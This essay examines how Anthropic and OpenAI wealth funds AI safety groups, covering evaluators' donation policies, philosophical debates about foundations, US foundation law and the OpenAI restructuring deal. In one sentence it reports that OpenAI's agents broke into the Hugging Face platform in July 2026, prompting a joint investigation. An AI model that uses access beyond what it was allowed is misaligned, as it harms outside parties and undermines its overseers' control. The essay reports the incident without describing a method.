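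Employees don't always give as their employer would like. In 2026, OpenAI staff rejected their leaders' politics and supported Anthropic's instead (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). At Anthropic, donors' interests may be harder to separate from the company's, because many people joined believing in its approach. These donors could sincerely favor evaluators who share that approach, and those evaluators' income would be affected in the same way as if the donors were protecting their shares.

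Whether the money reaches evaluators also depends on their rules about accepting it. Groups described most of the policies in the table to Transformer in March 2026; the one for Astralis comes from Manifund.

| Group | Work | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses it from companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
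| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | Accepts it from large AI labs |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Safety research and advocacy | No published policy on staff donations |
| Tarbell Center | Funds journalism and publishes Transformer | Refuses company gifts and, for now, staff gifts |
| Astralis Foundation | Makes grants | Refuses both |

METR told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice than its rule requires, turning down gifts "to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality". As written, the rule would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR. An engineer could also give to a pooled fund that then makes a grant to an evaluator, and a ban on direct gifts won't prevent this unless the evaluator asks where the fund's money came from. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but a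 charity that depends on donations from Anthropic employees might meet that standard if it owns no shares.

Transformer has a stake in the subject as well, since Coefficient is its main funder.

### Does the money depend on the share price?

AI safety groups may depend financially on Anthropic even without donations from its employees. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and that the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025. He concludes that METR and the rest of the field need Anthropic to survive. Nobody has confirmed his figures, and Moskovitz and Tuna haven't disclosed the size of their stake.

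If Bass is roughly right, and Anthropic shares make up 60 percent of the portfolio, a halving of the share price would cut the portfolio by 30 percent. Coefficient became more selective after Meta's shares fell in 2022, so such a drop could well reduce grants. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for checking AI companies would then shrink just as the need grew. That is true if the shares fall because of a dangerous accident, but the need may also shrink if they fall because AI has disappointed investors.

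Coefficient Giving has partly addressed the problem. Since October 2026, its standard practice has been to donate any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no stake in firms its policy grants might affect. It describes this as a rule for its impact investments going forward, which leaves open what happens to the older Anthropic stake.

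### Has anyone gone easy on a company?

No one has documented an evaluator softening a finding to please a donor, but this would be hard to spot. Evaluators have published some criticism. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers, who spent six days at its offices and published a joint investigation. This case is only a partial test of donor influence, because Redwood's main funders have ties to OpenAI's rival.

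Criticism of Anthropic is better evidence of the field's independence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report in October. Around the IPO, several safety researchers publicly broke with the company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on its first day of trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run a standards group, as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". So the field as a whole isn't captive. But METR has one of the strictest donation policies and Coxon had already quit, so neither shows how a group that relied on Anthropic employees' gifts would behave.

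University research on AI ethics has depended on companies for longer. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They compared this to the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists. Their data show how common the funding was, but not whether the professors who took it reached different conclusions. Companies also tend to fund prominent researchers, who might have held the same views without the money.

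### Predictions for 2031

In March 2026 a writer on an effective altruism forum predicted that within five years, money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding. The writer also expected groups that had called for binding limits on AI development to grow more slowly than the field, and METR to grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found large government or other non-industry funding. The writer would accept being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half the money and evaluators' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

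Anthropic shareholders could supply more than 40 percent of AI safety funding by giving a small part of what the company's founders and employees have pledged. If all other funding stayed at $1.85 billion a year, they would need to give about $1.2 billion a year. The pledges came to about $188 billion in late November. If the donors paid out 10 percent of that a year, they would reach $1.2 billion by giving AI safety one dollar in every 15. If they paid out 0.9 percent, the OpenAI Foundation's recent rate, they would need to give AI safety nearly three-quarters of the money. If Bass is right about Good Ventures, some of Coefficient's money already comes from Anthropic shares. Anthropic money would already make up more than 40 percent of the field's funding if about three-quarters of Coefficient's AI grants came from those shares.

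The prediction about groups that want binding limits has weak early support. Total funding is set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Tallinn, the large donor most open about wanting restrictions, is putting about $34 million into his fund's main round, the same as in 2025. He has also promised up to $10 million to Lightcone Commons and at least $5 million for a prize for safety inspections between AI labs, but his giving would still grow by less than half. Nobody has yet compared the groups' own budgets.

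### Would the field exist without these donors?

Berger answers the critics by arguing that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He told Smith that governments move too slowly, that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and that the public AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but that most voters wouldn't back, which is close to Weisbrod's account of why charities exist. He also denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation".

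The historical part of this defense is strong. Without Coefficient, the other funders on Manifund's list would have provided about $157 million in 2025, less than 30 percent of the total, and some of them entered the field only after Coefficient's grantees had built it. The defense is weaker as an argument about the future, because a funder that was essential to starting a field can still be too large a part of it ten years later. Coefficient makes nearly the same point in its article on the need for more funders.

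Other sources of money are growing, but many have AI investments of their own. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated aim of holding it to its ethical commitments. Grantees can still spread their risk among such funders. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But a sharp fall in AI shares could force several of those funders to cut back at once.

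Astralis is the clearest exception. It pools money from over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from major AI companies, their employees and governments. Even so, by August it had raised more than $60 million in 2026, most of it for work in Europe and Asia, where Coefficient's American money is least welcome. Its $100 million target for the year is about 5 percent of the field's expected funding.

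## Whether rich donors should decide

Alexander Berger defends Coefficient Giving's role in AI safety by pointing to what its money has built. Some critics of large donors could accept all of that and still object, because their complaint is about who decided how to spend the money.

### Reich's case for foundations

Voters can remove a bad official and customers can abandon a bad company, but nobody can do either to a foundation, which the judge Richard Posner called "answerable to nobody". Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, started from Posner's point in a 2013 essay for Boston Review and added that grantees rarely criticize the people they hope will fund them. A donor can also fill the board with relatives and write instructions that bind it long after her death.

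Reich still thinks a democracy designing its institutions from scratch would have reasons to allow foundations. One is pluralism. Like Weisbrod, he argues that private money can pay for things the median voter won't support, such as avant-garde art.

His other reason is discovery: a foundation can back a risky experiment for decades, while politicians need results before the next election and companies before the next quarterly report. Even the largest foundations are too small to run a successful program for a whole country, so a foundation succeeds when governments or businesses copy its idea. Reich's examples include public libraries, Pell Grants for college students and the 911 emergency system.

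Reich trusts the discovery argument more than the argument that foundations add variety. Small donations can also support unpopular causes, and the variety that foundations add reflects the tastes of the rich. According to the publisher's summary of his 2018 book *Just Giving*, he therefore wants ordinary donors to decentralize decisions about public goods and foundations to pursue discovery.

### Do the AI fortunes meet his conditions?

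Reich's pluralism argument assumes that donors want different things. The four AI pools have about five effective deciders, or fewer if the donors think alike. They could still pay for things that Congress won't, which would add some variety to government's choices, but far less than the variety of views among the public. *Policy Plutocrats* (2016) reports that more than half of almost 200 leading philanthropists had serious policy ambitions. Critics saw these ambitions as a way around democratic processes, but the donors also paid for groups that speak for marginalized people.

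Two participants in the Boston Review debate wanted to limit the scale of foundations by capping their assets at $5 billion or $15 billion. Reich answered in *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that a cap wasn't urgent, because the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year was "puny" beside the more than $600 billion that the public spent on schools.

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations, according to TNW. That is about 5 percent of current public school spending and more than 40 percent of federal spending on basic and applied research. Reich's comparison with national totals would be much weaker at that size. If the donors pay out as slowly as the OpenAI Foundation has so far, they will give about $4 billion a year and his comparison will still hold. But it reveals little about small fields such as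 AI safety.

Philanthropy helps society discover good ideas only if a donor runs an experiment that others would avoid, the public can see the results, and governments are free to reject the idea. Rockefeller's molecular biology program comes close to meeting these conditions. The Gates Foundation's teacher ratings fell short because many states had adopted similar ratings years before the foundation published its honest evaluation.

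AI donors may publish too little about their results. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich complained that rich donors set up philanthropic LLCs partly to avoid foundations' disclosure rules. In Quartz's *Philanthropists don't deserve our gratitude, says a Stanford ethicist*, he said people should be skeptical of donors who don't submit their findings for democratic approval. Anthropic's fund is an LLC, so it can keep its failures private, although the company may choose to publish them.

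Education historian Diane Ravitch thinks Reich is describing the past. Ravitch (2013) agreed in *Funding Conventional Wisdom* that the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations once tried out diverse ideas for schools, but wrote that they had receded about a dozen years earlier. She objected to the newer foundations' coordinated push for one set of reforms. Reich wondered whether she would have complained if they had pushed reforms she liked. The question is fair, but coordination is a problem by his own standard, because three foundations promoting the same idea are running something close to one experiment.

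Reich doesn't claim that foundations meet his standard. He wrote that he didn't know whether they deliver enough discovery to justify their tax subsidy.

### Saunders-Hastings on rule by gift

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, accepts that many donors mean well and that their gifts can save lives. But in her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that even beneficial gifts can harm relations between equals. In an interview about the book, Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she describes two main worries. Donors can take control of matters that citizens should decide together, such as how schools work, and they can be paternalistic, treating the people they help as poor judges of their own good.

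Her worry about control applies even to donors who are neither selfish nor corrupt. Her earlier article *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) argues that public-spirited influence can be undemocratic, even when it bypasses officials. A donor who persuades a school to change its curriculum in return for a gift has made public policy without any official's help.

In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that a gift can be paternalistic even if the recipient is free to refuse it. In their example, rich parents set up a trust for their children, who will be able to support themselves and have no claim to the money. It pays out when each child turns 18, 30 and 45, provided that the child meets the parents' conditions, such as spending the money only on housing or education. The children are better off with the trust than without it, and they can turn it down.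 But Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the parents have insulted their children by arranging to override their judgment for decades. A foundation that renews a charity's grant every few years, on its own conditions, can end up treating the charity in a similar way.

The reasons for a condition also matter. Giving someone $10 worth of soap because she might waste $10 in cash is paternalistic, but it isn't necessarily paternalistic to give vaccines in a country where cash couldn't buy them.

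Saunders-Hastings doesn't think small donors automatically solve the problem. Thousands of them can fund a religious charity that controls services other people need. She describes giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and choose causes together, as deliberative but "aristocratic". She worries more about large donors because they can bargain for conditions and check that recipients meet them.

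The number of funders affects a recipient's bargaining position. A clinic with only one possible funder has to accept that funder's conditions or close, but a clinic with five can reject one funder's conditions and apply to another. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the right response to unfair terms is usually to strengthen the recipient's bargaining position, so having several independent funders would help by their standard too.

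Saunders-Hastings would allow the tax deduction only for unrestricted grants. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she suggested taxing money that now goes to foundations and letting anyone compete to direct it, with a jury or lottery choosing the winners. Reich replied that this resembled existing public grant agencies, which politicians already interfere with. The US Senate had recently voted to stop the National Science Foundation from funding nearly all political science. He also said foundations are a cheaper way to experiment, because most of their money is private.

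Reckhow (2023), reviewing Emma Saunders-Hastings's book, complained that its advice on paternalism depends on donors choosing to restrain themselves. MacKenzie Scott has largely done this by letting recipients spend her gifts as they like, though she still decides who receives them.

### The effective altruist answer

Effective altruists start with the people who could be helped. Suppose bed nets save a life for $5,000 and new clinics save one for $15,000. A donor who puts $100 million into nets saves 20,000 people. If she splits the money evenly between the two for the sake of variety, she saves about 13,300. On this view, the roughly 6,700 people she could have saved but didn't have a stronger complaint than citizens who wanted a say in the decision.

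Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* rejects a version of this argument. The argument is that investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so a donor who knew the best cause should put everything into it. Coefficient diversifies anyway, partly because returns fall as a cause gets more money.

The arithmetic above assumed that every dollar for nets does as much good as the first. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* warned that giving ten times as much to a cause might do only twice as much good. Suppose that the first $10 million for nets saves 2,000 people and the next $90 million saves only another 2,000, or one person per $45,000, while clinics still save one per $15,000. The table shows what the donor's $100 million could do.

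| Nets | Clinics | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 4,000 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 6,200 |
| $0 | $100 million | 6,700 |
| $10 million | $90 million | 8,000 |

The best choice is to fund nets until the cheap opportunities run out and spend the rest on clinics. A donor with only $10 million should put it all into nets. This fits Coefficient's advice that small donors can reasonably concentrate on one cause, while large ones should spread their money.

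Falling returns are a reason to fund several causes, but they don't show that several people should choose them. A single donor can save all 8,000 by funding several causes. If ten donors with $10 million each all choose nets because nobody checks what the others are doing, they will save only 4,000. Independent donors avoid this mistake only if they watch one another or have different priorities.

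Coefficient's other main reason for diversifying is moral uncertainty. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) noted that some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance, while others think they matter at least 1 to 10 percent as much as humans. Suppose $1,000 can either buy one person a year of good health or keep 500 hens out of cages for a year. If each hen's year counts for 1 percent of the person's, the hens' benefit is five times as large. If it counts for nothing, the money spent on hens is wasted. Better data on hens may not settle this, so Coefficient divides its budget among four worldviews, centered on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any one standard.

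*Billionaire philanthropy part 7*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, is more skeptical. It argues that effective altruists are committed in theory to following evidence, but that in practice a few donors' views of what is worth funding have a sizable influence.

### The donor-freedom view

Defenders of donors' freedom think people shouldn't need the public's permission to give away their own money. The economist Christopher Coyne, replying to Reich, compared setting up a foundation to buying a fancy car, since both are voluntary ways to spend a fortune. On this view, owners should follow their own consciences in spending their money, and their consciences differ. Investor Peter Thiel reportedly urged Elon Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge because Bill Gates would give the money "to left-wing nonprofits" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).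 If all three men were taxed instead, Congress alone would decide how to spend the money collected.

In 1983, US Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell called tax subsidies for nonprofits an "indispensable means of limiting the influence of governmental orthodoxy", but he agreed in the same case that a university that banned interracial dating could lose its tax exemption. Private money can also keep unpopular research going, as it did for Harvard's stem cell scientists under the Bush administration.

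Early opponents of foundations had worries similar to those of today's critics. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* reports that when John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, a contemporary called it "repugnant to the whole idea of democratic society". Congress never granted the charter, but Rockefeller set up the foundation anyway, and defenders can point to the molecular biology it later paid for.

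In his 2019 Slate Star Codex post *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, Scott Alexander worries that attacks on billionaires' giving will hurt charity far more than they hurt billionaires. This is plausible, since a billionaire who is criticized more for giving money away than for keeping it has a reason to keep it.

Taxing large donors would not leave the state as the only decider. Berger's $40 billion a year is less than a tenth of American giving, so other donors would remain, along with state and local governments. The federal government also already spends far more than the largest donors give. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism?* puts the 2024 federal budget at almost $7 trillion and the giving of the top 50 donors at $16 billion. An extra $40 billion would raise federal spending by about 0.6 percent. The loss of large donors' money would be most serious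 in fields that the government refuses to fund, or funds only on its own terms.

The appeal to conscience also applies to only about $188 billion of the $430 billion in AI money, the part in the founders' pledge and the employees' program. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's company-owned fund or the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors are supposed to follow the charity's mission rather than their own wishes.

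### Compared with what?

Reich judges a large gift partly against the taxes that the public would otherwise have collected. He retells a story about the financier George Soros, who reportedly ended an argument at his foundation by saying the money was his. A junior employee replied that about half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury, and didn't stay long in the job. Half is too high for the largest gifts from founders. If a founder would otherwise have sold her shares, the Treasury covers about 27 percent of a $1 billion gift, so the subsidy gives the public a claim to a say over roughly a quarter of it. The subsidy argument is also weaker against LLCs, which get smaller tax benefits but disclose the least.

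*Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, compares giving with private consumption. Voters don't have to approve the purchase of a book or some candy, and the essay argues that scrutinizing gifts more strictly would discourage generosity. A commenter replied that consumption has a natural limit. Larry Ellison's $200 million yacht may be close to the most one person can enjoy, but a billionaire can keep giving and affect more and more people's lives. Reich told Coyne that if foundations are just another form of consumption, Coyne should want to abolish the tax incentives and charge sales tax on setting one up. Defenders of donor freedom could accept both changes and still hold that donors should decide where their money goes.

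Saunders-Hastings compares large gifts with a system that lets many more people direct the public subsidy. The AI pools look narrow by comparison, since thousands of citizens would replace about five effective deciders. But small donors might struggle to pay for projects with large fixed costs, such as a research station.

The right comparison depends on the proposal. A wealth tax would replace giving with government spending, so its supporters have to show that the government would spend the money better. Public criticism might lead a donor to give differently or to keep the money, so Alexander's worry is most relevant to that. A change to the tax deduction directly affects only the subsidized part of a gift.

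The forum essay also argues that voters have already approved large-scale philanthropy, because their representatives wrote the tax rules that encourage it. Saunders-Hastings, in *Critical Dialogue*, an exchange with the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, replies that national elections don't settle communities' objections to what donors do in their schools or hospitals. She writes that the name above an art gallery's door might be nobody else's business until the name is Sackler, the family that owned the maker of the painkiller OxyContin.

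### Can anyone rank the causes?

Donors can compare two programs that prevent malaria deaths. If they could also compare preventing malaria with funding opera or reducing the suffering of hens, a small expert staff might do more good than thousands of amateurs, and concentrated giving would be less worrying. Coefficient thinks there is plausibly no neutral way to settle disagreements about values. If so, the case against letting one organization settle them is stronger, because expertise in malaria prevention doesn't make someone an authority on how much hens matter.

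Coefficient could answer that somebody has to spend the money and that funding four worldviews is fairer than funding one, but its staff still choose the four. They leave out an outlook that prizes reciprocity and shared social bonds, which Coefficient mentions as an example of a view that no common scale can capture. Someone with that outlook might well favor a congregation or neighborhood association over a distant malaria program. A donor with different values would be more likely to fund that outlook.

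### Is influence a harm when the results are good?

In 2000 the Gates Foundation launched a program against HIV/AIDS in Botswana, which had one of the world's highest infection rates. By 2005 AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but deaths in pregnancy and child mortality had risen. Critics suspected that higher salaries supported by the foundation had drawn doctors away from primary care. The head of the Global Fund, which worked with the foundation, admitted that such programs might have a "distorting effect", but said that the fund's job was to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The timing alone doesn't prove that the program caused the increases.

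An effective altruist would count the lives saved and lost. A defender of donor freedom would note that Botswana's elected government had accepted the program. Saunders-Hastings and Reich would object even if the program had saved more lives overall, because people in Botswana had too little say over changes to their own health system. But they think the good effects of the Gates Foundation's work probably far outweigh the bad, and that it would be outrageous for the US government to block the program.

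The two sides disagree less about Botswana than their principles suggest. If the critics were right about the doctors, giving local officials more control might have saved lives as well as shown respect. The harder cases are those where showing respect means saving fewer lives. *Where should anti-paternalists donate?* points out that cash lets poor families choose for themselves, but that some health programs may do several times as much good. According to an abstract of Saunders-Hastings's *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism* (2019), donors have to balance respect for relationships against people's welfare, so she doesn't hold that respect should always come first.

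Cash respects each family's choice of what to buy for itself, but it doesn't solve the free-rider problem. Families who receive $200 each may still end up without a street lamp or a clean river, even if they all want both. Someone has to organize a group decision, and a donor who wants to respect the group's judgment has to find a way for its members to make that decision together.

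## Legal limits on large foundations

In 1910, Congress had a chance to give the public a formal say over a great fortune when John D. Rockefeller asked it to charter his foundation. The Rockefeller Foundation's own history describes a widespread fear that his money would tackle public problems without public oversight. Attorney General George Wickersham called the plan "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth", according to NonProfit PRO. Rockefeller's advisers responded with a revised bill that capped the foundation at $100 million, stopped it from hoarding income, and let a panel that included the president, the chief justice and several university presidents veto new trustees. The House passed it, but the Senate never did. In May 1913, New York State chartered the foundation without any of these limits, leaving the public with less control than Rockefeller had offered.

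The next challenge began in April 1914, when Colorado's National Guard attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow. About 20 people died, many of them children. The Rockefellers controlled the mining company. Months later their foundation hired Mackenzie King, a future prime minister of Canada, to study labor relations, and he also advised the family on its own labor troubles. The federal Commission on Industrial Relations, led by the lawyer Frank Walsh, questioned John D. Rockefeller Jr. about the attack and King's work.

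In the commission's 1915 report, Walsh and his allies argued that the men who controlled industry were extending their control to education and social services. They wanted to require a federal charter for every large general-purpose foundation. The charter would limit the foundation's size, powers and savings and open its books to inspectors. They also wanted much more public spending on education and social services to offset the foundations' influence. Fewer than half of the commissioners signed this part, and Congress enacted none of it.

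Two House committees returned to the subject in the early 1950s, this time because conservatives suspected foundations of helping communism. The Cox Committee largely cleared them but objected that most had their headquarters around New York and chose trustees who lived nearby. It urged them to look for people "residing West of the Hudson River" (Katz and Soskis, 2018, *Looking back at 50 years of U.S. Philanthropy*). The Reece Committee was more hostile. Its lawyer, René Wormser, wrote in *Foundations* that the main danger was the use of foundation money "for political ends".

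From 1961, Representative Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, collected records showing that rich families used foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. In 1965 the Treasury proposed rules against these abuses. To spread decisions more widely, it also proposed limiting the donor and related parties to a quarter of the board seats after a foundation's first 25 years, but Congress never adopted that limit.

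Political objections to the Ford Foundation's grants then sped up the push for legislation. The foundation had funded voter registration in Cleveland before the city elected its first Black mayor, and had given grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy. At House hearings in 1969, Patman asked whether Ford had "a grandiose design" to change the country. The Senate Finance Committee voted to make foundations close after 40 years, but the full Senate removed that limit. The remaining restrictions became part of the Tax Reform Act of 1969.

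### What each rule prevents

Before 1969, a manufacturer who owned a company worth $100 million could give 60 percent of it to his own foundation and deduct the gift. He could then keep running the company, rent it a building that the foundation owned, and pay no dividends, so that charities got almost nothing. The private foundation rules in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 made each step difficult or illegal.

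The self-dealing rule bans almost all sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, meaning major donors, their relatives, the foundation's managers and businesses that these people control. Earlier law allowed such deals on fair terms, which left officials to prove that the terms were unfair. The current rule applies even when the terms are fair or favor the foundation, so a donor who sells his foundation a $2 million building for $1 million still breaks it. He owes a penalty of 10 percent for each year the deal stands, and 200 percent if he refuses to undo it.

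The payout rule stops a foundation from saving indefinitely after its donor has taken the tax deduction. The 1969 version required a foundation to distribute its whole income or about 6 percent of its assets, whichever was greater. Congress lowered the percentage to 5 in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981. The manufacturer's foundation, with $60 million of shares, must now spend about $3 million a year even if the shares pay no dividend. That sum can include grants, reasonable running costs, and gifts to donor-advised funds (DAFs), where the money can remain undistributed.

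The cap on business holdings keeps a donor from using a tax-exempt fund to control a company. A foundation and its insiders together may normally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Since the manufacturer still owns 40 percent himself, his foundation would have to sell nearly all of its shares, usually within five years.

The lobbying rule puts a penalty tax on money that a foundation spends to support or oppose a particular bill. In response to the Cleveland grants, the act also allows foundations to pay for voter drives only if the drives are nonpartisan and cover at least five states. A foundation may still publish research or support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. The Gates Foundation's campaign for the Common Core school standards shows how much influence foundations can still have within these limits.

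### What the rules changed

New foundations became rarer after the act. The Foundation Center counted about 22,000 foundations in 1975 and roughly the same number in 1980. Research collected in Teresa Odendahl's *America's Wealthy and the Future of Foundations* (1987) examined the slowdown, including through interviews with wealthy people. The act also reduced the deduction for gifts to foundations, and the 1970s brought high inflation and weak share prices, so the rules were probably not the only cause. The slowdown didn't last. Katz and Soskis report that the number of foundations rose from about 18,000 in 1966 to 67,700 in 2014.

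The evidence on the effect of the 1969 minimum payout rule is mixed. In 1966 foundations held about $19 billion and granted $1.2 billion, or 6.3 percent. In 2014 they held $831.6 billion and granted nearly $55 billion, or 6.6 percent. The sector therefore gave at about the same rate before the rule as it did 45 years after it. Both totals include small foundations that receive new donations every year and grant them almost as quickly, which raises the average. Akash Deep and Peter Frumkin, in *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (2001), found that foundations kept their payouts close to the legal minimum even when their investments earned much more. The rule probably forces the least generous foundations to give something, but many others seem to treat the minimum as a target.

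The act's effect on politics is harder to measure. Capital Research Center (2018), a conservative group that studies foundations, questions the usual account that the hearings turned into "naked attacks" on foundations that backed progressive causes and frightened them out of politics for years. It also cites a Rockefeller account in which the act "helped to restore Congressional confidence" that foundations used their wealth for charity. Both accounts could be true, since rules that scared trustees may also have protected foundations from harsher ones, such as the 40-year limit.

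### Which rules reach the AI money

| Rule | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund, a company-owned LLC | Donor-advised fund | Founder's own shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing ban | Weaker version: insiders may deal with it at a fair price | No | Donor can't take grants, loans or pay from the account | No |
| 5 percent payout | No | No | No | No |
| 20 percent cap on a business | No | No | Yes | No |
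| Lobbying limits | May lobby a little | None in law | The sponsoring charity may lobby a little | None |

None of them is a private foundation, so the payout rule doesn't apply to them. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name. If it were a private foundation, its 26 percent stake in OpenAI would exceed the 20 percent cap. It could become a private foundation if it failed to keep showing that enough of its support comes from the public, as public charities generally must. But gains from selling shares don't count in that test, so selling OpenAI stock wouldn't by itself change its status.

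The rules for foundations don't cover LLCs or personal fortunes. Congress imposed those rules in exchange for the charitable tax deduction, and an owner who puts shares in an LLC hasn't taken that deduction yet. The only limit on political spending by Anthropic's fund is the company's promise not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for that purpose.

In 2006 Congress extended the cap on business holdings to donor-advised funds (DAFs), but the cap would barely constrain Anthropic's founders. The seven together own about 10 percent of the company, so they could put all their shares into one DAF account and stay under the 20 percent limit, unless the votes attached to their special share count toward it. If a founder put $17 billion into a private foundation, the foundation would have to spend around $850 million a year, but a DAF holding the same amount would not have to spend anything.

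Attempts to tighten the rules have mostly failed. A 2021 Senate bill would have required donors to distribute money from donor-advised funds within 15 years to get their full tax benefits, but it never came to a vote. In 2025 the House voted to raise the tax on investment income from 1.39 to 10 percent for foundations with more than $5 billion in assets, but the Senate dropped the increase. It would not have applied to any of the four AI pools.

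An earlier technology fortune escaped the rules in a similar way. Howard Hughes gave his aircraft company to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which spent little for decades. The institute argued that it was a medical research organization, which would exempt it from both the payout rule and the business cap. After Hughes died, Delaware's attorney general went to court over who controlled the institute, and in 1984 a judge appointed new trustees. They sold the company to General Motors the next year for about $5 billion. In 1987 the institute settled with the tax authorities by paying $35 million and agreeing to spend an extra $500 million over ten years. It became a major funder of science only after the new trustees had sold the company.

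### The insurer conversions

The closest precedent for OpenAI comes from California in the 1990s. Nonprofit health insurers had grown large with the help of tax exemptions, and some wanted to become for-profit companies. Regulators let them convert on the condition that the value the insurers had built up as nonprofits went to charity.

Setting the price was the hardest part. Health Net's managers first valued the company at around $100 million. Competing bids and pressure from regulators raised the figure, and in 1992 the new California Wellness Foundation started with $300 million plus a large block of shares. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved its most profitable business into a company called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of it to the public. Blue Cross then argued that it owed charity nothing because it was still a nonprofit itself. Regulators and consumer groups disagreed, and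 in 1996 Blue Cross gave up more than $3 billion. By then WellPoint had a stock market price, so nobody had to rely on the company's own estimate.

The Blue Cross money went to two new foundations. The California HealthCare Foundation received the WellPoint shares and had to sell them over time and pass most of the proceeds to the California Endowment. Within a few years the fortune no longer depended on one insurer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes that all three foundations had boards separate from the companies that produced the wealth.

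The comparison is imperfect because the health foundations had no reason to run an insurer and so lost little by giving up control. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its control over the company may advance that mission more than its grants do. A regulator who copied the 1990s model exactly would have made the foundation independent but ended its control over the company.

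### What the coalition asked for and what the states agreed

In April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to follow the insurer precedent. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) urged Bonta to halt the plan, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and move them to one or more independent nonprofits. Its main evidence that the existing board couldn't protect the assets was that in November 2023 the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, had to take him back, and lost the members who had pushed him out. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

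OpenAI soon dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, after pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms:

- The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, for as long as it keeps a special class of stock called Class N.
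- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, and must pay for the experts he hires to review it.

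The agreement sets no payout rate and doesn't require the Foundation to sell any of its OpenAI shares. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers that the price was fair to the charity. Delaware did more. Its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. Coalition leaders wrote in Fortune (2026) that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Moelis's role makes that claim look too strong, unless they mean a formal appraisal that outsiders can check.

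Critics disagreed about the result. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Experts who spoke to CalMatters thought the company might still find ways around the nonprofit that nominally controls it. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had made sure charitable assets would serve "their intended purpose".

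A year later, the board was still the weakest point. Paul Christiano was appointed to the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent member. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board. Those nine must decide whether the Foundation should sell shares in a company they also direct.

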